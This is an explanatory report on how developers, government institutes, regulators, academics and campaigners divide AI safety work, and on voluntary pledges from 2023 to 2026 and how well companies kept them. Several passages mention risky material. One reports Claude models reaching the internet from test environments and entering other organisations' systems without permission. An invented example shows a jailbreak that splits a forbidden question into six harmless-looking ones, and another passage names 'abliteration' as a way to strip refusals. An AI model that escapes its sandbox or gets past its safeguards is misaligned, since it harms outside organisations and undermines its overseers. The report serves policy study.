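# Public and private collaboration on AI safety: how companies, governments, universities and civil society divide the work

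## Who does what in AI safety, and why does no single party do it all?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or behaviour their makers cannot control. Companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups share the work. A handful of companies build the most capable systems and hold most of the information about them. Governments test some of these systems before release and, in a few places, can punish companies that break rules. Academics and specialist testing organisations look for faults, which campaigners and journalists publicise. Most of this cooperation is voluntary, so a company can stop taking part.

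Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in November 2026 that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The White House, however, has favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

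### The parties and the basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to one year behind the best, so a model loses frontier status as better ones overtake it. A developer is a company that trains and releases frontier models. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated danger level. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the framework might require tighter security before release.

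An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Red teaming is an evaluation in which people or programs try to make the system fail, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation, including red teaming, that happens before the public can use the model.

Governments have two roles that are easy to confuse, testing and regulation. Testing institutes examine models, usually by agreement with the developer, and cannot issue fines. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Regulators enforce any laws that apply.

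Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models. METR, for instance, measures how well models carry out research and other long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research tests whether models hide what they are doing. External auditors have a broader job. They check whether a developer's controls and claims meet a stated standard. An evaluator might test whether a model can write working attack code, while an auditor would also check whether the company secured the model as it said it had, and who signed off. Civil society means the non-profit groups, campaigners and others who act in public life outside government and business.

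The rules for these parties range from voluntary promises to legal duties. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Under self-regulation, an industry sets and enforces its own rules. Under co-regulation, industry still writes or applies the detailed rules, but it does so under a legal duty that the state can enforce.

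### What each party has and lacks

Developers have the model, the computing power, the training records and the staff who understand them. They also gain money and market position by releasing early. If a four-week test delays a launch, the company bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the harm from a missed fault would fall on other people. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Competition makes the conflict worse because a careless company can spend less on testing and still make much the same safety claims as a careful one, and customers have trouble telling them apart.

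A team that sincerely believes its model is safe has the same reasons to stop looking for problems as a team that suspects it isn't. As a result, according to Brundage and colleagues, insiders lack credibility despite their access, and the outsiders who would be more credible often can't get that access.

Governments can compel disclosure and punish, if a legislature has given them the power. They also have classified information that a developer may lack and would need to judge the results when testing whether its model could help build a weapon, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. Governments tend to lack staff, speed and, sometimes, distance from politics. CAISI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).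 Its officials were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

University researchers contribute research methods, usually publish their results, and are relatively independent of companies' launch schedules. Few have the computing power to train models near the frontier, so they mostly study smaller models or products already on sale, which limits what they can establish. Public documents also rarely give the exact conditions of a company's tests or enough detail to tell whether the company left out an unwelcome result.

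Specialist evaluators can get more access, but on the developer's terms. They usually get non-public information through one-off contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what they may publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests run by companies or by vendors that companies pick. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test some models, though again mostly by invitation. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

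Civil-society groups can speak freely because they have no contract to lose, but without a contract they also have little access. They can still question whom the testing serves. For example, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public.

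### One model, from training to a reported fault

Suppose a developer called Larkfield trains a model called Heron. Both are invented, but the steps follow current practice fairly closely.

During training, almost no one outside Larkfield has access to Heron. Larkfield's engineers may already be using early versions, which could leak or misbehave, and outsiders would probably not know. When training ends, Larkfield's safety team runs the evaluations in its safety framework. Heron scores above the company's danger threshold on biology, so the team adds filters that block certain questions and answers, then red-teams the filters to see whether they work.

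Next, Larkfield gives a government institute access for two weeks. Testers with security clearances try questions that Larkfield could not have written, and they report back privately. An outside evaluator starts at about the same time. An evaluator like this might repeat the company's tests to confirm the results, use its own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. This one repeats the hacking tests with differently worded instructions, and Heron's score moves from just under the danger line to just over it.

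The division of labour matters most at this point, because the evaluator can object and the institute can advise, but under a purely voluntary arrangement only Larkfield can delay the launch. The company adds a safeguard, releases Heron on the planned date and publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests and known risks.

Three weeks later, a doctoral student finds that Heron will answer a forbidden question if she breaks it into six harmless-looking ones. She can show that the fault exists but can't find out whether anyone has exploited it, because only Larkfield has the usage logs. The company fixes the fault in a few days and then has to decide whom to tell. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government's AI task force has told developers to report incidents. OpenAI has proposed a scheme for public reporting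 that would bring in outside auditors for complicated cases, but Curi notes that it is also voluntary. A campaign group compares the student's finding with the assurances in the system card and publishes the mismatch. A regulator can demand the logs if a law covers the matter, but otherwise nothing more may happen after the press coverage.

Across the whole field, the tasks divide roughly like this:

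| Task | Developers | Government institutes | Regulators and courts | Universities | Evaluators and auditors | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Train and release frontier models | No | No | Small models only | No | No |
| Test | At every stage | Before release, by agreement | Seldom | Mostly after release | By contract, or on public versions | Public versions |
| Verify claims | Check their own work | In part | Can demand evidence where a law allows | Repeat published tests | Their central task | Compare promises with public records |
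| Disclose | Choose most of what the public sees | Publish some findings | Can compel disclosure where a law allows | Publish papers | Publish what the contract permits | Publicise findings and leaks |
| Report faults | Hold the logs | Receive some reports | Receive reports the law requires | Report what they find | Report to the client, sometimes to the public | Collect and publicise cases |
| Enforce | Can delay or withdraw a model | No power to punish | Fines, orders and damages | No | Can refuse a clean opinion | Publicity, some lawsuits |
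| Pay | Own staff, many outside testers | Taxes | Taxes | Grants and university funds | Client fees or donations | Mostly donations |

The last row may affect the others most. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor hired this way depends on the company it is judging to give it its next contract.

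### The case for a third party beside firm and state

The standard argument for giving outsiders a formal place is older than modern AI. It comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how states police business in general. The book begins with the case for self-regulation. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite studied, the parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. The company's inspectors were also better trained and knew where to look. *Responsive Regulation* concludes that firms are often more able than the state to regulate themselves, but not necessarily more willing.

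One answer they propose is enforced self-regulation, a strict form of co-regulation. Each firm writes its own rules, the state approves them or sends them back, and breaking the approved rules is an offence. The firm's head of compliance must tell the regulator whenever management overrules the compliance team, and failing to do so is a crime. At Larkfield, this would mean that the regulator had to be told if management went ahead with a launch over the safety team's objections.

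This still leaves the firm and the regulator dealing only with each other, which can be modeled as a game. The firm can cooperate by complying or defect by evading. The regulator can cooperate by enforcing flexibly and overlooking technical breaches, or defect by punishing every breach. Write T for a player's payoff from defecting while the other side cooperates, R for the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating while the other side defects. If T > R > P > S, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with P when they could have had R.

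Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) gives the condition for cooperation to last when each side copies the other's last move. The weight δ that each side puts on the next round, which includes the chance that there will be one, must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With illustrative payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these thresholds are one-half and two-thirds, so δ must exceed two-thirds. Regulators who expect to deal with the same few firms for years are likely to meet this condition.

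The same familiarity also leads to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to watch. The article models this as a regulator that gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its own. Its gain from punishing a cheating firm, rather than letting the matter go, is then α(P − T) + (1 − α)(P − S). With the same numbers this is 1 − 5α, so once α reaches 0.2 the regulator no longer has a reason, within that round, to punish the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite do not think all capture is bad, since a sympathetic regulator is also less tempted to treat a firm harshly when it is honestly trying to comply. But they want something to keep capture from going too far.

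Some evidence supports this worry. A study of 96 Australian agencies, cited by Ayres and Braithwaite, found that regulators prosecuted less readily when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from that industry. The authors point out that this can be read equally well as healthy cooperation or as capture. Frontier AI closely fits the description. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to the companies they would be policing, and that an Anthropic employee recently moved there. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former insiders make good testers. Both sides may be right, but the usual remedy, rotating inspectors so that they don't get too close to the firms, is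 hard to apply when so few people can do the job.

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a full participant in regulation alongside the regulator and the firm. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part when the two negotiate, and has the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. Their simplest example is workplace safety, where a union representative accompanies the inspector, receives the report and can bring a case if the inspector will not. The third party can also be a business group. For car safety, they suggest the trade association of car-rental firms, which has its own reasons to want sound cars. Insurers or large business customers might play a similar role in AI.

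Third parties in AI have little of those three powers. Evaluators see only what their contracts allow, which is generally less than the developer knows. Campaigners may get a hearing, but they seldom take part in the real decisions. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not an offence, so no one can prosecute it. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that tripartism fails when the weaker party has neither power nor information, and that legal rights alone do not fix this. The state may also have to pay for the weaker party's technical experts.

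In theory, a third party can be captured too. Adding a watcher for every watcher would never end, so Ayres and Braithwaite rely on rivalry: if information about regulatory deals is open to many groups, a group that becomes too lenient risks losing its place to another. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critical review of their book, objects that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. Ayres and Braithwaite called their case for tripartism purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it holds. For AI, this rivalry looks weak at present, because it needs several competent groups that can see the same evidence, and developers still decide who sees most of it.

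## What have AI companies promised, and to whom?

Since July 2023 the leading AI companies have signed four main sets of voluntary commitments. They made the first to President Biden's White House, the second to the British and South Korean governments, the third to President Trump, and the fourth alongside a group of governments in Paris. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. Over three years the promises have become more definite about who inside a company does what and, since December 2026, about when, but not about how much risk is too much. None carries a penalty for a company that breaks it.

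### The White House commitments, 2023 to 2024

The first signatories, in July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets out eight promises. The companies would:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders, for misuse, national security risks and harm to society;
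2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) against theft, including theft by insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report faults, for instance by paying rewards;
5. help people recognise AI-made sound and images, for instance through watermarks;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and what they are and aren't suitable for;
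7. give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Where promises in the July version concerned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. Companies therefore took on no new duty to test or report on the products people were already using.

The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* points out that the companies already red-teamed their models before release, and that the commitment does not specify what the testing will involve or who will do it. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a newsletter article, adds that the agreement includes no way to check whether a company has kept its word.

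Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was more positive. He noted that the first seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models, which made their agreement meaningful (CNAS, 2023). If every serious competitor makes the same promise, the competition problem described earlier eases, because a careful company has less reason to fear that a careless one will undercut it. But companies need to be able to check whether the others are complying, and the commitments gave them no way to do so.

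The government later supplied some of the missing detail as guidance, which was also voluntary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), which announced the widening of July 2024, also lists guidelines from the US AI safety institute, CAISI's predecessor, on how developers can prevent misuse of their models and be more open about them.

The companies said they intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such rules, so on a plain reading the commitments still hold, although the administration that received them left office in January 2025.

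### The developers' own forum

The companies' second promise to the White House included setting up or joining a forum for shared safety standards. Within days, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Anna Makanju, then an OpenAI vice president, explained in The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) that companies working on the most powerful models needed to "align on common ground". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in TAG24's *Tech giants form AI supergroup to step up safety* that companies creating AI have a responsibility to keep it safe, secure and under human control.

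The Forum publishes guidance on testing and security, supports research, and lets its members share safety information that they would not want to make public. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts by outsiders to attack or misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

The six-question trick that worked on Heron, the invented model from the previous section, may well work on other companies' models. If Larkfield were a member, it could warn the other members within hours, before the method spread. A government institute could pass on the same warning, but it would first have to hear of the fault.

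The Forum is a trade body funded by its members. It cannot inspect a member's models or fine anyone, and warnings shared only among members don't help outside developers or the public. It is best seen as a way of keeping the second White House promise, and it does little to help check whether companies keep the other seven.

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, as an international AI summit opened in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. According to *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024), the first group included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. The White House commitments and the two main texts of 2026 have no Chinese signatories.

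AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists three intended outcomes: companies manage the risks of their models, are accountable for how they do it, and are open about it. The main tool for all three is a safety framework, which each company agreed to publish before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of these policies to METR's own work in 2023. Companies typically plan to evaluate a model during training and both before and after deployment, and they may revise their policies as they learn more.

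Under the most demanding promise, a company first sets thresholds, which are levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It then assesses its model against these thresholds and applies safeguards where the model exceeds them. If no safeguard can bring the risk back under the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model at all".

The promise would have applied to Heron once its biology test result was above Larkfield's danger line. Larkfield could probably have kept the promise by adding filters and going ahead, because Larkfield itself chose the line, ran the test and decided whether the filters worked. The Seoul text encourages companies to consider outside evaluations and consult their home governments on thresholds, but only as appropriate. The companies also agreed to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

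According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, companies may withhold commercially sensitive information if revealing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society, although they agreed to give governments more detail than the public. Each company weighs that harm and benefit for itself.

Even so, this was an advance on 2023. Once a company has published a threshold and a procedure, outsiders can check its conduct against them, which is hard to do with a promise to "prioritise research". The next section covers whether the companies met the February 2025 date and how good their frameworks were.

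### The Joint Commitment, September 2026

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some lists name SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of it. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed earlier commitments in 2023 and 2024, did not sign this one. The document is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.

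The accord runs to two pages, including the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
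- **Internal monitoring.** A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- **External audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from those running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

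The clause on hacking responds to incidents during AI companies' tests. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents.

The design resembles financial oversight in a large company, where staff keep the accounts, an internal team checks them, an outside firm audits them, and a board committee hears from all three. It addresses a weakness in the earlier pledges. According to METR, the safety policies it compared expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, whereas the six companies have now agreed to have both.

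At Larkfield, the four layers would have changed who knew about the problem. An internal team separate from the engineers would have tested the biology filters, and an auditor would have checked that team's work. If the auditor had picked up the evaluator's finding that Heron scored just over the hacking line, it would have reached the directors. The layers might not have changed the launch date, because Mascellino's account requires a company to fix problems once someone has identified them but doesn't require it to do so before release.

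The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which overlaps with the work of the Frontier Model Forum. The 2023 signatories had treated their promises as a bridge to regulation, but the 2026 signatories said only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said that the industry should police itself.

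Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, and the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since begun following up on the accord.

Opinion on the text is divided. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the intention was to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague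 Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and expected hacking incidents to have worse consequences as models improve.

One critic, Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because developers make unsafe decisions and the public bears the consequences. By contrast, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the White House that innovation and safety do not conflict.

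Pascal has the stronger argument, at least as a description of incentives. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns, without effect, months before the breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its reporters had seen company emails in which executives called for faster model testing. An external auditor might have brought such concerns to the board's attention sooner, but would not have reduced the company's incentive to avoid a delay.

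Another complaint, which dates back to 2023, is that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had already promised to, as NPR observes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, more or less accepted that the accord was incomplete, telling reporters that "this is a start".

### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026, after a meeting between the six companies and the task force, the White House published some. Stan lists them:

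| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have independent directors meet to review compliance, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

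All five were still pending in early December. The first four are firm on paper and the fifth is only an aim.

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, which is slightly odd because an auditor needs a standard to check against. There may be a good reason, since an auditor hired early could help show where the standards are weak. But an auditor that helps shape a standard and then certifies that the company has met it is partly checking its own work.

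The companies will also write those standards themselves, so the same grade from two auditors could mean different things. Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later. Of the five items, companies have to announce only the roadmap, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether they have done the other four. A later section discusses who should count as an independent auditor.

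### The Paris Call, November 2026

The text that the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration is the same one that the French presidency released as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Published lists of who signed it on 9 November 2026 differ. An article in The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), counted six countries and ten companies. The list used here is the one that the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November, with nine of each:

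- **Governments:** France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Canada, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn.

The United States did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI, four of the six companies behind the Joint Commitment.

All signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public store for them. They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is the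 strongest wording in any of the four texts, but it requires only what each country's standards require, so it adds no obligations in countries that have none.

Two clauses apply only to governments. In the first, they recognise a need for legal frameworks that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. In the second, they commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The second clause is more concrete, and no other main pledge includes anything like it.

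Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to being able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Their commitment to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Those arrangements leave access largely to the developer, so this commitment changes little.

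On other matters the wording is weaker. Developers *acknowledge* the risk that users will remove safeguards from models with openly published weights, including by "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's internals so that it stops refusing requests. They *recognise* that internal governance must include continuous risk management, monitoring for new capabilities, and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They say they are working on a clear governance structure with independent oversight, which the six companies in Washington had already promised to create.

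Two of the three main commitments are made in the name of "policy makers, researchers and developers", but everyone on the Dutch list signed as a head of state, a head of government or a chief executive. No university or research institute signed, and no clause deals only with researchers.

The third main commitment concerns warnings. The signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and early signs of serious harm. They agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help them do this.

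CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Call is too weak. That is fair on enforcement. It is also fair on timing, because the signatories wrote of the "urgency" of tangible and immediate results but set no date for any. The complaint is less fair to the shutdown clause, because an evaluator with enough access could test whether a company can stop a model running in its own data centres.

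### What became more specific

The table below sets the four texts side by side.

| | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 | 9 |
| Governments | US | UK and South Korea, as hosts | US | 9, as signatories |
| Central promise | Test, secure and report on new models | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Set up four layers of control | Disclose risks and be able to shut models down |
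| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The company, with outsiders as appropriate | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | National authorities, and independent evaluators where appropriate |
| Dates | None | Framework by February 2025 | Five, added in December 2026 | None |
| Limit on risk | None | Each company sets its own | None reported | None |
| When to stop | Not covered | If risk stays above the company's own limit | None reported | Shutdown must be possible, but no trigger |
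| Penalty for breach | None | None | None | None |

The clearest improvement is in who does the checking. In 2023 no one in particular was responsible for it, but by the end of 2026 six companies had agreed to assign it to a team, an auditor and a board committee. The promises also now apply earlier in a model's development. The White House list dealt mostly with public releases, whereas both 2026 texts cover training, when a model can already do damage if it reaches the internet.

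By contrast, only the Seoul promise, of the four, limits risk with a rule for when a company must stop. Nothing similar appears in accounts of the Joint Commitment. An auditor under the Joint Commitment could check whether a company had followed the framework it published under the Seoul promise, but nothing currently obliges companies to have the audit done that way.

The commitments also cover a narrower range of subjects. The 2023 list included bias, privacy and the labelling of AI-made images, while the Joint Commitment's controls deal with hacking, weapons and models that misbehave. People who worry most about catastrophic risks may see this as progress, but it is also close to the neglect of everyday harms that the Center for Democracy and Technology warned about.

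In 2023 the companies promised to report to the public, but under the Joint Commitment the auditor's findings go to the board. The published accounts mention no duty to share them with anyone else, including the government that asked for the audit.

This makes it harder for anyone to complain of a breach. None of the four texts gives customers, rival companies or members of the public a right to enforce it, so the nearest thing to a remedy is ordinary consumer law. A company that advertises a safety practice it doesn't follow may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deception. When Trump was asked in September who would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noted, not the Commission.

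## Have companies kept their promises?

As far as outsiders can tell, companies have partly kept their promises. By the end of 2024, the companies that signed the White House commitments had published evidence of doing about half of what they promised. They did worst on protecting their models from theft and best on labelling AI-made content, partly because many of them make no images or sound to label. The Seoul promise to stop when a model is too dangerous looks weaker than it did in 2024, because four leading developers have since softened their own pledges to pause.

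### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check so far in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and scored the 16 signatories on all of them. A company got a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship.

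Two team members scored each item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording, which is plausible because one of the promises is simply to protect children.

OpenAI met the most indicators, 25 of the 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23, Microsoft with 22, and Amazon and Meta with 20 each. IBM met 16, Nvidia and Salesforce 15 each, Palantir 14, Cohere 13, Scale AI 12, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 11 each. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, met 4 (13%).

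Wang and colleagues give an average score of 52% in their published abstract, but the scores in their full table add up to 256 out of 480 points, or 53%. The table below uses the scores from the full table.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | What one indicator adds to a company's score on this commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% | 25 points |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | 14 points |
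| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 25 points |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% | 25 points |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% | 33 points |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 33 points |
| Encourage outsiders to report faults | 2 | 34% | 50 points |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) | 33 points |

All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. None met the researchers' standard for a lasting programme to help citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI safety institute.

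The low score for red-teaming is more worrying because it was the first promise on the list and the closest to safety testing. Seven companies documented internal red-teaming that was broad enough to count, and eight documented external red-teaming. Some of the eight, including Nvidia and Stability AI, earned the point by taking part in a public red-teaming contest. Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every type of risk named in the pledge, including a model's ability to copy itself.

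### One promise, from wording to score

Protecting model weights is a good example of how the scoring works. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so this promise matters for most of the others. Wang and colleagues drew three indicators from it:

| Wording of the pledge | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights "in an appropriately secure environment" | Yes. It describes secure research environments that protect weights. | Yes. It describes controls that need two people to approve access, among other measures. |
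| Run "a robust insider threat detection program" | No evidence found. | Yes. Its safety framework mentions an insider-risk programme. |
| Limit access to "those whose job function requires it" | Yes. It describes an internal system that controls who can reach the weights. | No. It describes tools for managing access, but does not say that they restrict access to weights. |
| **Score** | **2 of 3 (67%)** | **2 of 3 (67%)** |

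One indicator counts for 33 percentage points of a company's score on weight security but only 3.3 points (1 ÷ 30) of its overall score. If OpenAI had published a paragraph confirming that it watches for insider threats, its weight security score would have risen from 67% to 100% and its overall score from 83% to 87%. The average overall score across all 16 companies would have risen by about 0.2 points.

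There are two figures for weight security for the same reason. In the full table, Palantir gets all three points by default because the researchers do not think it develops frontier models. The total is then 11 points out of a possible 48, or 23%, and ten companies score zero. Without Palantir's three points, the total is 8 out of 48, or the 17% given in the abstract, and 11 companies score zero. The lower figure better reflects what companies had shown, since Palantir's points were not awarded for anything it did.

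It also follows that the order of the top four companies means very little. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are each one indicator apart, while the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. The paper's text also gives slightly different figures from its table, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied on 83%. The gap between these four and the companies on 11 or 12 points is far too big for such differences to explain.

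### How much weight the scores can bear

A score of zero can mean either that a company did not do what it promised or that it did it but told no one. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish, so a company could in principle score zero on any of the other seven and still have kept its word.

Searches also miss relevant material. For the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate scorecard discussed below, researchers searched by hand for information on six companies, and an AI agent searched separately for the same information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed for 13 of 100 indicators per company, and the researchers found material that the agent had missed for 8. Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool alongside their own reading, which should have helped, but they say companies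 often remove documents or bury them deep in their websites.

Companies have a legitimate reason to say little about weight security, because a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could presumably have disclosed as much without harm. This seems right for such general indicators, since confirming that an insider-threat programme exists reveals almost nothing. A company that won't confirm even that in public could let an outside auditor do so. Some of the zero scores are also less alarming than they look, because Meta and IBM release the weights of their main models openly and so have less to guard, though the pledge still covers models they have not released.

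A score of zero is hardest to excuse on public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. Only Anthropic met all seven indicators. Eleven of the 16 companies had published no safety evaluations of their flagship model that covered severe risks such as biological weapons or child safety. Amazon said it red-teamed its model but did not report the results. Nvidia published safety results, but none on chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

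Other features of the method raise scores. A company that makes no images or audio gets full marks for labelling them, and nine companies received four points each this way. Companies also lose no points for bad conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, would earn a point for publishing Heron's safety tests. Its score would not change when the student later got round Heron's filters, because the evidence came from her and not from the company.

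Correcting for these problems changes the average only slightly. Removing the points that companies received by default, for labelling and for Palantir's weight security, lowers it from 53% to about 49%. Counting the eight commitments equally, so that public reporting no longer has more than three times the weight of fault reporting, also gives 49%. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of what companies had documented, but their actual conduct may differ.

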